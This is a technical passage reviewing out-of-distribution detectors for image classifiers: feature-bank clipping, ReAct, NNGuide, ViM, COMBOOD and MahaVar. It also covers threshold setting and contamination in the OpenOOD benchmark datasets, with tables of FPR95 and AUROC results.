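Their main results use a different detector, NNGuide, which Park, Jung and Teoh (2023) introduced in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. NNGuide multiplies the classifier's confidence by a nearest-neighbour similarity. The table shows its FPR95 with and without clipping.

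| OOD dataset | NNGuide | NNGuide with clipping | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 12.19% | 8.72% | 3.47 |
| SUN (scenes) | 31.20% | 29.64% | 1.56 |
| Places (scenes) | 38.15% | 37.78% | 0.37 |
| Textures | 24.73% | 20.43% | 4.30 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 33.11% | 29.88% | 3.23 |
| Average | 27.88% | 25.29% | 2.59 |

Average AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.937. The gain on Places could be due to chance. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* puts the standard error of an FPR95 at no more than 1/(2√n) for n OOD images, or 0.5 percentage points for the 10,000 images in the usual Places subset. The gains on iNaturalist and textures are much larger than their standard errors.

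The pattern across datasets only partly fits the explanation based on near-OOD inputs. Clipping improved NNGuide by more points on textures, which Liu and colleagues treat as far-OOD, than on iNaturalist. But it removed a larger share of the errors on iNaturalist (28%) than on textures (17%). Even with clipping, NNGuide did worse on textures than the plain kNN detector, which had an FPR95 of 15.57%.

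Clipping the bank also helps less when the network limits unusually high activations in new inputs. On the four datasets other than OpenImage-O, clipping lowered NNGuide's average FPR95 by 2.43 points without that limit and by 0.96 points with it.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, clipping reduced NNGuide's average FPR95 from 9.63% to 8.72%. The rate fell on all five OOD datasets, by between 0.43 and 1.32 percentage points. This was the best average in the comparison, but plain kNN did better on SVHN house numbers, with an FPR95 of 1.23% compared with 2.14% for NNGuide with clipping.

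### Why SSD gains little

SSD, which scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, improved much less than the other detectors. The worked example would suggest the opposite, because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, which an outlier inflates. Clipping the example's 10 to 5 lowers the channel's variance from 7.5 to 1.48 and its mean from 3 to 2.375. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input at 9 then rises from 4.8 to 29.6, while that of an input at 1 rises only from 0.5 to 1.3.

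Liu and colleagues suggest that the clipping limits may not match SSD's assumptions about the shape of the features. Another possible reason is that extreme values distort the variance less in a real bank. In the example, one value in eight is an outlier and accounts for most of the variance. The ImageNet bank has nearly 1.3 million vectors, and its outliers may be rarer and less extreme.

### The effect of λ and the added time

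When Liu and colleagues raised λ for the kNN detector from low values, detection first improved, then worsened as λ approached 100. They explain that a low λ discards useful differences between training examples, while a high λ leaves extreme features in place.

Clipping adds little computation because the builder does it only once. Total processing time over the five ImageNet OOD datasets rose from 258.18 to 262.64 seconds for kNN and from 74.71 to 79.85 seconds for SSD. The bank stays the same size, so clipping doesn't reduce the memory or search time that a kNN detector needs.

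### The simulation and its assumptions

Liu and colleagues also used a simulation to explain why clipping should help. They drew random features for a training example, an ID input and an OOD input, then estimated the probability that the ID input was closer to the training example. Clipping the training example's features raised this probability in every setting they plotted.

The simulation makes specific assumptions about each feature:

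- Training examples and ID inputs follow the same Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.
- OOD inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution that peaks at the same point but has a wider spread and can be skewed to one side.
- Clipping limits training values to within 1.96 of the mean, which affects 5% of them.

A single feature shows why clipping helps under these assumptions. If the stored value is at the centre, the closer input is the one that deviates less from the centre, which is the ID input about 70% of the time when OOD values are symmetric and twice as spread out as ID values. If the stored value is far to the right, the closer input is the one farther to the right. That is the ID input only half the time with symmetric distributions, and less than half the time if OOD values are skewed to the right, which matches the reversed order that Liu and colleagues observed for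 extreme features. Clipping moves the stored value towards the centre, so the closer input is more likely to be the ID one.

The result depends on OOD values being more spread out than ID values. If OOD values were half as spread out as ID values, a stored value at the centre would be closer to the ID input than to the OOD input only about 30% of the time, compared with half the time for a stored value far to one side. Clipping would then make detection worse. The simulation therefore builds in a version of the distance assumption, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs with typical features.

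The simulation can't show whether clipping makes rare familiar inputs harder to recognize, because it draws each familiar input independently of the training example, from a single distribution with no classes. In a real bank, a familiar input with extreme features may belong to the same class as stored examples with similar features, and clipping moves those examples away from it. The simulation also measures the distance to one random training example, whereas a kNN detector uses the distance to the k-th nearest of many.

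### How to choose λ

The paper does not give the λ used for its main results or explain how to choose one, although performance depends on it. If a researcher picks the value that works best on the test datasets, the reported gain will be larger than a builder should expect on new inputs.

Zhang and colleagues address this problem in their benchmark by providing separate images for tuning. For ImageNet, they set aside 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OpenImage-O images. A builder could choose λ on such a set and then measure the gain on other OOD datasets. Without OOD images, a λ close to 100 is more cautious because it leaves the bank almost unchanged.

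### Which network the results describe

Liu and colleagues report using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but don't name the training loss. Their results for the unclipped kNN detector suggest that the loss was contrastive. The table compares the FPR95 of that detector with the FPR95 values Sun and colleagues reported for two networks.

| OOD dataset | Unclipped kNN in the clipping paper | Contrastive network | Ordinary network |
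|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.40% | 30.18% | 59.77% |
| SUN | 51.12% | 48.99% | 68.88% |
| Places | 60.71% | 59.15% | 78.15% |
| Textures | 15.57% | 15.55% | 10.90% |

The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10. The unclipped kNN detector averaged 10.68% in the clipping paper, much closer to the 11.07% for Sun and colleagues' contrastive network than to the 29.15% for their ordinary one.

The paper that introduced NNGuide provides further evidence. Park and colleagues downloaded their ResNet-50 from the public repository for the kNN detector. On iNaturalist, the maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 29.74% with their network and 29.70% in the clipping paper, and the energy score had 20.98% and 20.94%. Because the figures are so close, both papers probably used the same trained network.

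If so, the reported gains apply to a network whose features already suit distance scoring. An ordinary classifier may have more extreme features for clipping to correct, or its extreme features may carry more information about the classes. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

Comparisons within the clipping paper are also more reliable than comparisons with other papers. On iNaturalist, Park and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 37.53% for the unclipped kNN detector, about 7 points higher than the clipping paper did on what was probably the same network. They used 1% of the training features and k = 10, but the same change raised FPR95 on iNaturalist by only 0.65 points for Sun and colleagues, so other implementation details probably contributed. The unexplained difference is larger than the 5.65-point improvement from clipping.

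### The missing tests on harder images

iNaturalist provides the main evidence that clipping helps with near-OOD inputs but, as mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues class it as far-OOD. Their near-OOD datasets for ImageNet are NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 images from 980 classes outside the standard ImageNet list. The clipping paper tests neither.

The results for ResNet-50 in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* show how much harder these images are. The table gives the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 detectors achieved on each dataset.

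| OOD dataset | Lowest FPR95 with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 31.4% |
| NINCO | 59.4% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | 80.2% |

The last dataset contains 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that annotators found to show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labeled as an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed or a related species. The kNN detector accepted 91.5% of the images as familiar, and its AUROC of 0.541 was barely better than guessing.

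Clipping would help here only if these images resemble extreme stored features more than typical ones. The 21 detectors did not include Feature Bank Enhancement, and no one appears to have independently tested it on any of the three harder datasets.

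## Combining distance with other signals

Clipping the bank changes only the stored features. A builder can also alter the features of each new input, or combine the distance with another score that fails on different inputs. Most of these additions introduce at least one new setting, and several improve detection on some kinds of unfamiliar input but worsen it on others.

### ReAct: clipping the new input

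ReAct, short for rectified activations, caps every feature h_i of a new input at a threshold c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

The builder usually sets ReAct's threshold, c, at a chosen percentile of the feature values from familiar inputs. ReAct applies this one threshold to all features and limits only high values, unlike the bank clipping described in the previous section.

The method targets unfamiliar inputs that produce very large values in a few features, which can inflate a logit. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. A familiar input with features (3, 3, 3) has a logit of 9, and an unfamiliar one with (1, 2, 9) has a logit of 12. Capping each feature at c = 3 leaves the familiar input's logit at 9 but lowers the unfamiliar input's logit to 6.

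ReAct is most often used with the energy score. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, *Catalyst* reports an average FPR95 of 57.48% for the energy score alone and 30.77% with ReAct. The effect on a distance score is harder to predict, because ReAct's clipping can turn a feature vector towards the stored training features or away from them.

### Two conflicting results for ReAct with kNN

Sun et al. and Liu et al. both added ReAct to the kNN detector on a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. In the second row, the figure without ReAct is the average of the four separate results that Liu et al. list.

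| Experiment | FPR95 without ReAct | FPR95 with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 38.47% | 26.45% |
| Liu and colleagues | 39.45% | 39.11% |

With ReAct, the two experiments end up 12.7 points apart. The network is unlikely to be the reason, because the experiments start within a point of each other and the previous section gave evidence that both used contrastive training.

In the same comparison, ReAct lowered NNGuide's average FPR95 from 26.57% to 18.85% and raised that of SSD, the Mahalanobis detector, from 42.32% to 55.68%. Unless the threshold varied between scores, the clipping was strong enough to change the features substantially, so very mild clipping doesn't explain the second row.

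A more plausible difference is whether the stored features were clipped too. Suppose a stored vector is (8, 6) and a new familiar input has the same features. Clipping the input at c = 6 changes it to (6, 6), which points about 8° away from the stored vector, so the distance between them after normalisation rises from 0 to 0.14. Clipping both vectors keeps the distance at 0. Clipping only the new inputs could therefore cancel the benefit for kNN. It could also explain why SSD got worse, since clipped inputs would no longer match class means computed from unclipped features.

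As with clipping the bank, the order of clipping and normalising matters. If the builder normalises first, any threshold above 1 does nothing, because no value in a vector of length 1 can exceed 1. This can't fully explain the second result, which did change slightly.

Neither group reports the clipping threshold with its result or says how it treated the stored features, so the cause is unclear. The safer procedure is to clip the stored and new features at the same threshold before normalising either.

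Results also conflict for ReAct with the energy score. On a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, with the same six OOD datasets, Ghosal and colleagues found that ReAct raised the average FPR95 from 57.07% to 75.06%, whereas *Catalyst* reports that it lowered the average from 58.92% to 52.89%. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, classification accuracy also fell from 75.14% to 66.56%, which suggests that ReAct's threshold was low enough to remove information the classifier needed.

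### NNGuide: confidence weighted by nearness

In NNGuide's product of confidence and nearest-neighbour similarity, neighbours count for more if the classifier is confident about them. Park and colleagues use the negative energy as the confidence S. With h for the input's features and h₍₁₎ to h₍ₖ₎ for its k nearest stored features, the score is:

NNGuide(x) = S(h) · (1/k) · Σᵢ S(h₍ᵢ₎) · cos(h, h₍ᵢ₎)

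A higher value means a more familiar input.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain that the second factor helps when an input lies between several similar classes. The energy score adds up contributions from all the logits, so it can be as high for such an input as for one that clearly belongs to a single class. For example, ten logits of 8 give an energy score of 10.3, the same as a single logit of 10.3 with the others far below it. Suppose the neighbours of both inputs also have energy scores of 10.3. If the familiar input has an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its neighbours and the unfamiliar one 0.6, their NNGuide scores are about 101 and 64.

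Unlike cosine similarity, the classifier's confidence grows with the length of the feature vector. By including confidence, NNGuide recovers some of the length information that the normalised kNN distance discards.

### ViM: the residual as an extra class

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds an imaginary "unfamiliar" class to the classifier. The builder first finds the main directions in which the training features vary. For a new input, the detector removes the part of the feature vector that lies along those directions and measures the length of what remains, the residual R(x). It then converts this length into a logit and computes the softmax probability of the extra class:

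v(x) = α · R(x)

ViM(x) = e^v(x) / (e^v(x) + Σᵢ e^fᵢ(x))

The fᵢ(x) are the ordinary logits, and a higher ViM score means a less familiar input. The factor α makes the average virtual logit on the training data equal to the average of the largest ordinary logit. If a classifier's logits are 10, 5 and 2, a virtual logit of 8 gives a score of 0.12 and one of 12 gives 0.88.

Ranking inputs by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by v(x) + E(x), where E(x) is the energy. So ViM adds a feature signal to a logit signal, while NNGuide multiplies the two kinds of signal.

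### What the added confidence gains and costs

The table gives the FPR95 that Liu and colleagues measured for the separate scores and the two combinations on their ImageNet ResNet-50.

| OOD dataset | kNN | Energy | NNGuide | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.40% | 20.94% | 12.19% | 19.02% |
| SUN | 51.12% | 46.90% | 31.20% | 40.47% |
| Places | 60.71% | 51.15% | 38.15% | 50.13% |
| Textures | 15.57% | 39.38% | 24.73% | 15.73% |
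| OpenImage-O | 36.61% | 42.17% | 33.11% | 31.06% |
| Average | 38.88% | 40.11% | 27.88% | 31.28% |

Compared with kNN, NNGuide removes more than half of the errors on iNaturalist but raises FPR95 on Textures by about 9 points. On the other four datasets, it beats both scores it builds on, which suggests that those two scores miss different images. On Textures, the energy score is much worse than kNN, and multiplying by it lets some confidently classified textures pass as in-distribution. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues found that all the logit-based scores they tried did about as well as random guessing on the "striped" images in Textures.

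ViM avoids this loss on Textures, but it gains less on iNaturalist and the two scene datasets. It also failed in the same group's CIFAR-10 experiment, with an average FPR95 of 45.63%, compared with 10.68% for kNN and 9.95% for energy. Since the energy score worked well by itself, the residual must have caused the failure.

How much NNGuide gains over kNN on some datasets and loses on others depends on the network. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) averaged results over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. The average FPR95 on iNaturalist was 56.87% with kNN and 39.39% with NNGuide, while on Textures it rose only from 36.90% with kNN to 37.71% with NNGuide.

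### Subspace nearest neighbours

Subspace nearest neighbours, introduced earlier as a response to high dimension, uses the classifier's weights to decide which features matter. An ordinary logit adds up the products of all the features and their weights for a class. The subspace version adds up only the s largest products:

f_c(x) = sum of the s largest values of w_c,i · h_i(x)

If the four products for a class are 6, 2, 1 and −2, the ordinary logit is 7 and the subspace logit with s = 2 is 8. The selected products can differ for every class and every image.

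The network must be trained with these logits, so the method is not post-hoc. The selection affects the detector only indirectly, because at test time the detector computes an ordinary kNN distance over all the retrained network's normalised features.

Retraining a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 lowered kNN's average far-OOD FPR95 from 18.50% to 14.99%, and its near-OOD FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images from 58.34% to 50.10%. Ghosal and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis distance on the retrained networks. Its average FPR95 fell from 44.55% to 34.68% when the training data was CIFAR-10, but only from 56.93% to 55.05% when it was CIFAR-100. Training took slightly less time than usual, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.14% to 75.59%, so the main drawback is having to train a new network.

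Features useful for classification may not be the ones that reveal unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues used a vision transformer to find the 32 directions most useful for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of unfamiliar classes. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to those directions improved detection on that dataset but made it considerably worse on iNaturalist and Textures. No selection of directions based on familiar data can account for all such differences between unfamiliar datasets.

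### COMBOOD: two distances from different layers

A second distance can add information if it draws on different features. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines the kNN distance on normalised penultimate features with a Mahalanobis distance on a much smaller set of numbers. The detector records the highest and lowest values that the image produces before each activation layer, so a network with 20 such layers supplies 40 numbers. These come from every depth of the network and retain information about magnitude, which normalising the penultimate features removes.

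The builder transforms these numbers to make their distributions more symmetric, standardises them, and fits a single mean and covariance to all the training data. Adding 1 to each variance keeps the covariance matrix stable. If r_k is the kNN distance, m is the Mahalanobis distance and n is the number of dimensions, the score is:

COMBOOD(x) = −√n · ln(r_k) − m²/2 + constant

Higher values mean more familiar inputs.

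Rajasekaran and colleagues left explicit weights out of the formula to spare users an arbitrary choice, but √n still acts as a weight. With n = 512, halving the kNN distance adds 15.7 to the score, as much as lowering the squared Mahalanobis distance by 31.4. They acknowledge that this balance between the two distances is not based on the data.

The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

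| Familiar data and test | Mahalanobis part | kNN | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 0.882 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

COMBOOD beat kNN in every row except near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, where the Mahalanobis part was weak. The far-OOD average for CIFAR-100 combines results that varied widely between datasets. On house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.977 because the Mahalanobis part alone reached 0.988. On handwritten digits, where that part scored only 0.604, the AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.777.

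Combining the distances also helped on scanned documents. Out of 500 test images, kNN misjudged 79 and COMBOOD 39.

### MahaVar: distances to all the classes

MahaVar uses the distances to all the class means, not just the smallest. A familiar input tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances vary widely, while an unfamiliar input is often at a more similar distance from many classes. Written so that a larger value means a less familiar input, the score is:

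D_var(x) = min over j of d_j(x) − α · Var_j[d_j(x)]

Here d_j is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class j after L2 normalisation, and Var_j is the variance of these distances across the classes. With α = 0, the score is Mahalanobis++.

Suppose there are four classes. A familiar input has distances of 2, 10, 10 and 10, and an unfamiliar one has 2, 4, 6 and 8. The smallest distance is the same for both, but the variances are 12 and 5. With α = 0.1, the scores are 0.8 and 1.5, so the unfamiliar input now ranks as less familiar.

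Neural collapse provides a theoretical reason for the pattern. When collapse is complete and the C class means all lie a distance K from each other, a familiar input's squared Euclidean distance is 0 to its own class mean and K² to each of the other C − 1 means, so the variance of these squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C².

Kim and Yoon prove that unfamiliar inputs have a lower variance than this if they point nearly at right angles to every class mean. For 1,000 fully collapsed classes, the cosine with each mean has to be below about 0.032, which is less than 2° from a right angle. Inputs that meet this condition don't resemble any class, so the guarantee doesn't cover the hardest cases. A stronger version of the theorem removes the condition, but it assumes that familiar features always lie in the space spanned by the class means, which Kim and Yoon describe as an idealised limit.

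In the ImageNet experiments, adding the variance lowered the average FPR95 over three networks from 47.42% to 44.74%. It lowered FPR95 on both near-OOD datasets, from 78.45% to 75.87% on SSB-hard and from 61.95% to 59.03% on NINCO, but raised it slightly on Textures, from 35.26% to 35.83%. The variance is a poor score by itself, with an average FPR95 of 88.90%.

The gain depends on the number of features relative to the number of classes, because 1,000 class means can't all be equally far apart in fewer than 999 dimensions. Average AUROC rose by about 0.012 on ResNet-50 (2,048 features) and Swin-B (1,024), but by only 0.003 on ViT-B (768).

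Detection performance depends on the weight α. The best values on validation images were 0.05 for the ResNet-50, 0.07 for ViT-B and 0.1 for Swin-B. Raising α to 0.2 on the ResNet-50 lowered the validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. Kim and Yoon also tried a version that uses a ratio and has no α. On the ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 39.96%, compared with 41.27% for the tuned version, but they had no comparable theoretical guarantee for it.

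### Scaling by activation strength

*Catalyst* multiplies an existing score by a factor γ that measures how strongly the last convolutional layers respond to the image. Convolutional networks usually produce a small grid of values for each feature and then average the grid into one number. The factor uses the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, called f_i here, capped at a threshold c and added up over all the features:

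γ(x) = Σᵢ min(f_i(x), c)

With the kNN distance, the method lowered average FPR95 from 66.81% to 37.52% on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 and from 64.05% to 31.11% on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

Two of the ImageNet figures are inconsistent. A detector that accepts 31.11% of OOD inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs can have an AUROC of at most 1 − 0.05 × 0.3111 = 0.9844, but the listed AUROC is 0.9846. At least one figure must be wrong, so the ImageNet gain needs confirming.

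Familiar inputs tend to have a larger factor γ. If the score is a negative distance, multiplying it by γ pushes familiar inputs further below zero and makes them look less familiar. Dividing the distance by γ, or converting it to a positive similarity before multiplying, avoids this problem.

### A plain sum of two scores

Each of these methods combines its signals in its own way, so its results don't show whether distance and confidence generally complement each other. Li and colleagues tested this more directly with Hybrid-Add, which puts the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum softmax probability on a common scale and adds them.

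The sum beat both of its components on Textures for some networks, but on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD it had no clear advantage over using one of them alone. ViM didn't consistently beat the separate scores either.

Adding two scores helps when one detects inputs that the other misses. If one score is much weaker on a dataset, adding it can hide the useful signal in the other, as happened with COMBOOD on handwritten digits. Because the logits are computed from the features, no combination of feature-based and logit-based scores can separate inputs whose features are identical.

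Hybrid-Add combines the two scores with fixed weights, so the experiment doesn't rule out gains from different weights. But choosing better weights requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs, and the best weights for one dataset may be wrong for another.

### When a combination is worth its extra settings

A combined score should be compared with the best single score for the network, not just with the score it modifies. Kim and Yoon tested many of these methods under the same conditions, with settings tuned on separate validation images. The table gives FPR95 averaged over all the OOD datasets, and the ImageNet figures are also averaged over the three networks.

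| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.24% | 39.78% | 78.26% |
| Energy with ReAct | 62.67% | 42.95% | 78.27% |
| kNN | 63.07% | 45.73% | 78.69% |
| NNGuide | 56.19% | 40.37% | 78.08% |
| ViM | 54.67% | 57.48% | 77.87% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 47.42% | 49.64% | 70.33% |
| MahaVar | 44.74% | 45.56% | 68.03% |

Replacing a poor score can improve detection more than adding a second signal to it. On ImageNet, NNGuide improves on kNN by about 7 points, while Mahalanobis++ improves on kNN by almost 16 without adding a weight to tune. On CIFAR-10, the energy score alone beats every combination in the table.

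If Mahalanobis++ is already the best single score and the network has at least as many features as classes, MahaVar is a reasonable next step. The gain is small, but MahaVar adds little computation because the detector already computes the distances to all the classes, and it needs no further storage. NNGuide makes more sense for a network that suits kNN, such as a contrastively trained ResNet-50, when the expected unfamiliar inputs look more like natural photographs than textures. It requires the feature bank and the confidence of every stored example. COMBOOD needs the bank and values from throughout the network, so it is easiest to justify when tests show that kNN misses inputs with unusual activation levels.

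Every added weight or clipping threshold also needs data for tuning. *Catalyst* uses familiar images with added noise as stand-ins for OOD inputs, which avoids collecting real ones but may favour settings that detect noise rather than new classes. Without realistic OOD images for tuning, a single score is safer unless a combination has already worked with fixed settings on similar networks and data.

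## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Every detector described so far gives each input a score, and the builder needs a threshold to act on it. Measuring how well the detector works also requires test images that had no influence on any earlier choice.

### The procedure

1. Build the feature bank, or the class means and covariance, from the training images.
2. Set aside two groups of ID images that the network never trained on, one for setting the threshold and one for testing.
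3. If the detector has settings to tune, such as k or a clipping limit, choose them with separate validation images and then fix them.
4. Compute the distance of each threshold-setting image from the finished bank, and sort the distances.
5. Choose an acceptance rate and read off the threshold. With 1,000 images and a rate of 95%, it is the 950th smallest distance.
6. Check that the detector accepts about 95% of the ID test images.
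7. Apply the same threshold to several OOD test sets, and report each result separately.

The images in the bank are unsuitable for setting the threshold, because each one is its own nearest neighbour. Leaving each image out of its own search, as in the circle example, removes this error, but the network was still trained on these images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that neural collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. Training features may therefore lie closer together than the features of new ID images, which would again make the threshold too strict.

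The threshold's accuracy also depends on the number of held-out images. With 1,000 images, the true acceptance rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a threshold meant to accept 95% may actually accept between 93.6% and 96.4%. With 100 images, the standard error is 2.2 points.

OOD images used for tuning must not reappear in the test. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tuned on 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and also removed those classes from the test. The test is still not fully independent if both sets come from the same source. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which shows the network some OOD images during training. It had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the methods, 0.883, but several methods that had seen no OOD images did better on far-OOD inputs. They point out that the OOD training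 images resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

Results from a single training run can also be misleading. Across three runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of near-OOD AUROC was 0.024 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.002 for kNN.

### What the threshold means in use

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, has an FPR95 of 40%, and receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. It flags 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and misses 40. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495 false alarms. Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or 11%, are correct.

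| Share of inputs that are OOD | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |

A better detector at the same acceptance rate would not reduce the false alarms. On 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 100 true alarms and still 495 false ones. Raising the acceptance rate for ID inputs to 99% would cut the false alarms to 99, but the higher threshold would also let more OOD inputs through, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many more. Using 1,000 images to set the threshold adds uncertainty, which alone could put the number of false alarms between about 360 and 630 at a target acceptance rate of 95%.

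The right acceptance rate depends on what follows an alarm. Asking for a second photograph takes little effort, so 495 false alarms may be acceptable, but sending each case to a specialist may take more work than the 60 detections justify. The 95% rate is only a convention that makes published results comparable.

### The OpenOOD test sets

Recent results for image classifiers mostly use the OpenOOD datasets. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets contain images of digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near and far labels changed between the 2022 version of OpenOOD and version 1.5 in 2023.

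| | *OpenOOD*, 2022 | Version 1.5, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, Species, ImageNet-O | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far-OOD | Textures, handwritten digits, house numbers | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

This explains the earlier disagreement over iNaturalist, which the paper on bank clipping correctly labeled near-OOD under the first version. A detector that does well on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O can count as good at near-OOD detection under the 2022 labels, but only at far-OOD detection under the newer ones.

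Version 1.5 sorts the ImageNet sets by difficulty, so its near-OOD inputs are harder to detect almost by definition. A set can be hard for reasons other than resemblance to the training data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this circularity by measuring how far each OOD set lies from the training set in the features of a separate CLIP network. They combine four distance measures and use a clustering algorithm to group the OOD sets. The grouping depends on the training data. Images of house numbers fall into a middle group for classifiers trained on CIFAR but into the far group for one trained on Tiny ImageNet.

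### Known classes in the OOD sets

Some OOD test sets contain many images that aren't OOD. For *In or Out?*, three researchers checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet, looking for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| OOD test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
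| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a known class. Places has a "hayfield" category and ImageNet has a class for hay, and the fungi in Species largely coincide with ImageNet's mushrooms. In other cases, an image happens to contain a known object. For example, the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras.

A detector is right to accept a photograph of a zebra as familiar, but the test counts this as an error. On Places, a perfect detector that flagged every truly unfamiliar scene and accepted 95% of the images showing known classes would have an FPR95 of about 57%. Sun and colleagues reported 59.15% for kNN on their contrastively trained network, but this figure is a poor measure of how many unfamiliar scenes it missed. A result far below 57% means that the detector wrongly flagged many images of known classes. NNGuide's 38.15% on Places,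 from the study of bank clipping, means that it flagged more than a third of them, if the study used the same subset.

Contamination also makes the advantage of better detectors look smaller, since they are more likely to recognise the known objects. When the researchers removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The same problem is probably part of why SSB-hard, which supplies most of the near-OOD images in version 1.5, is difficult.

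The three researchers built a clean replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They examined every image themselves, discarded any that showed a known object or left them in doubt, and kept 5,879 images in 64 classes. With NINCO, a builder can measure FPR95 for each class to see where a detector fails. The best detector in their study, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

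However, the researchers chose NINCO's classes partly because they were difficult. FPR95 on NINCO is therefore good for comparing detectors but doesn't estimate how many unfamiliar inputs a detector would miss in use. ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked alternative, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

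Other test sets have been unfair in different ways. Zhang and colleagues exclude two older sets of resized images because visible resizing artefacts made them trivial to detect. They also object to ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. This puts the maximum softmax probability at a disadvantage, because it had already failed on those images.

### Why kNN won in 2022 and lost in 2025

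Sun and colleagues found that kNN detected OOD inputs much better than the Mahalanobis distance. Three years later, Müller and Hein found that kNN was worse on average across 44 networks, especially when they normalised the features for the Mahalanobis distance. The table compares their FPR95 results for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet.

| Study | Training | ImageNet accuracy | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
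|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Ordinary | 75.1% | 54.7% | 87.4% | not tested |
| Müller and Hein | Ordinary | 80.9% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Contrastive | 79.1% | 38.5% | not tested | 63.2% |
| Müller and Hein | Contrastive | 78.7% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

The order most likely reversed for ordinary ResNet-50s because of the newer training procedure behind the network with 80.9% accuracy. The studies also used different OOD test sets. Sun and colleagues used iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes, one of them the heavily contaminated Places, while Müller and Hein used the five sets in OpenOOD v1.5. This difference can't be the main reason for the reversal, because Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same five sets as Müller and Hein, and kNN still beat the plain Mahalanobis distance. The AUROCs were 0.711 against 0.554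 on near-OOD inputs and 0.902 against 0.743 on far-OOD inputs. Their network had an accuracy of 76.2%, close to that of the older network in the table.

For the contrastively trained network in the last row, normalising the features for the Mahalanobis distance is enough to reverse the order.

It is unclear why SSD+ (63.2%, third row) did far worse than kNN, since it also normalises its features, according to Müller and Hein. Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting a separate Gaussian to each class, whereas Müller and Hein use one covariance for all classes. With about 1,280 training images per class and 2,048 features, separate covariances would be hard to estimate. This could explain the gap if the implementation matched Sun and colleagues' description.

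Sun and colleagues gave a more general explanation for kNN's success. They argued that features don't follow the Gaussian distribution that the Mahalanobis distance assumes, and their statistical test on each class rejected the Gaussian model. But a model can fail such a test and still rank inputs well. They also suggested that the Gaussian assumption is less workable with 1,000 classes. Later results count against this, because the Mahalanobis distance did well on many networks with the same 1,000 classes.

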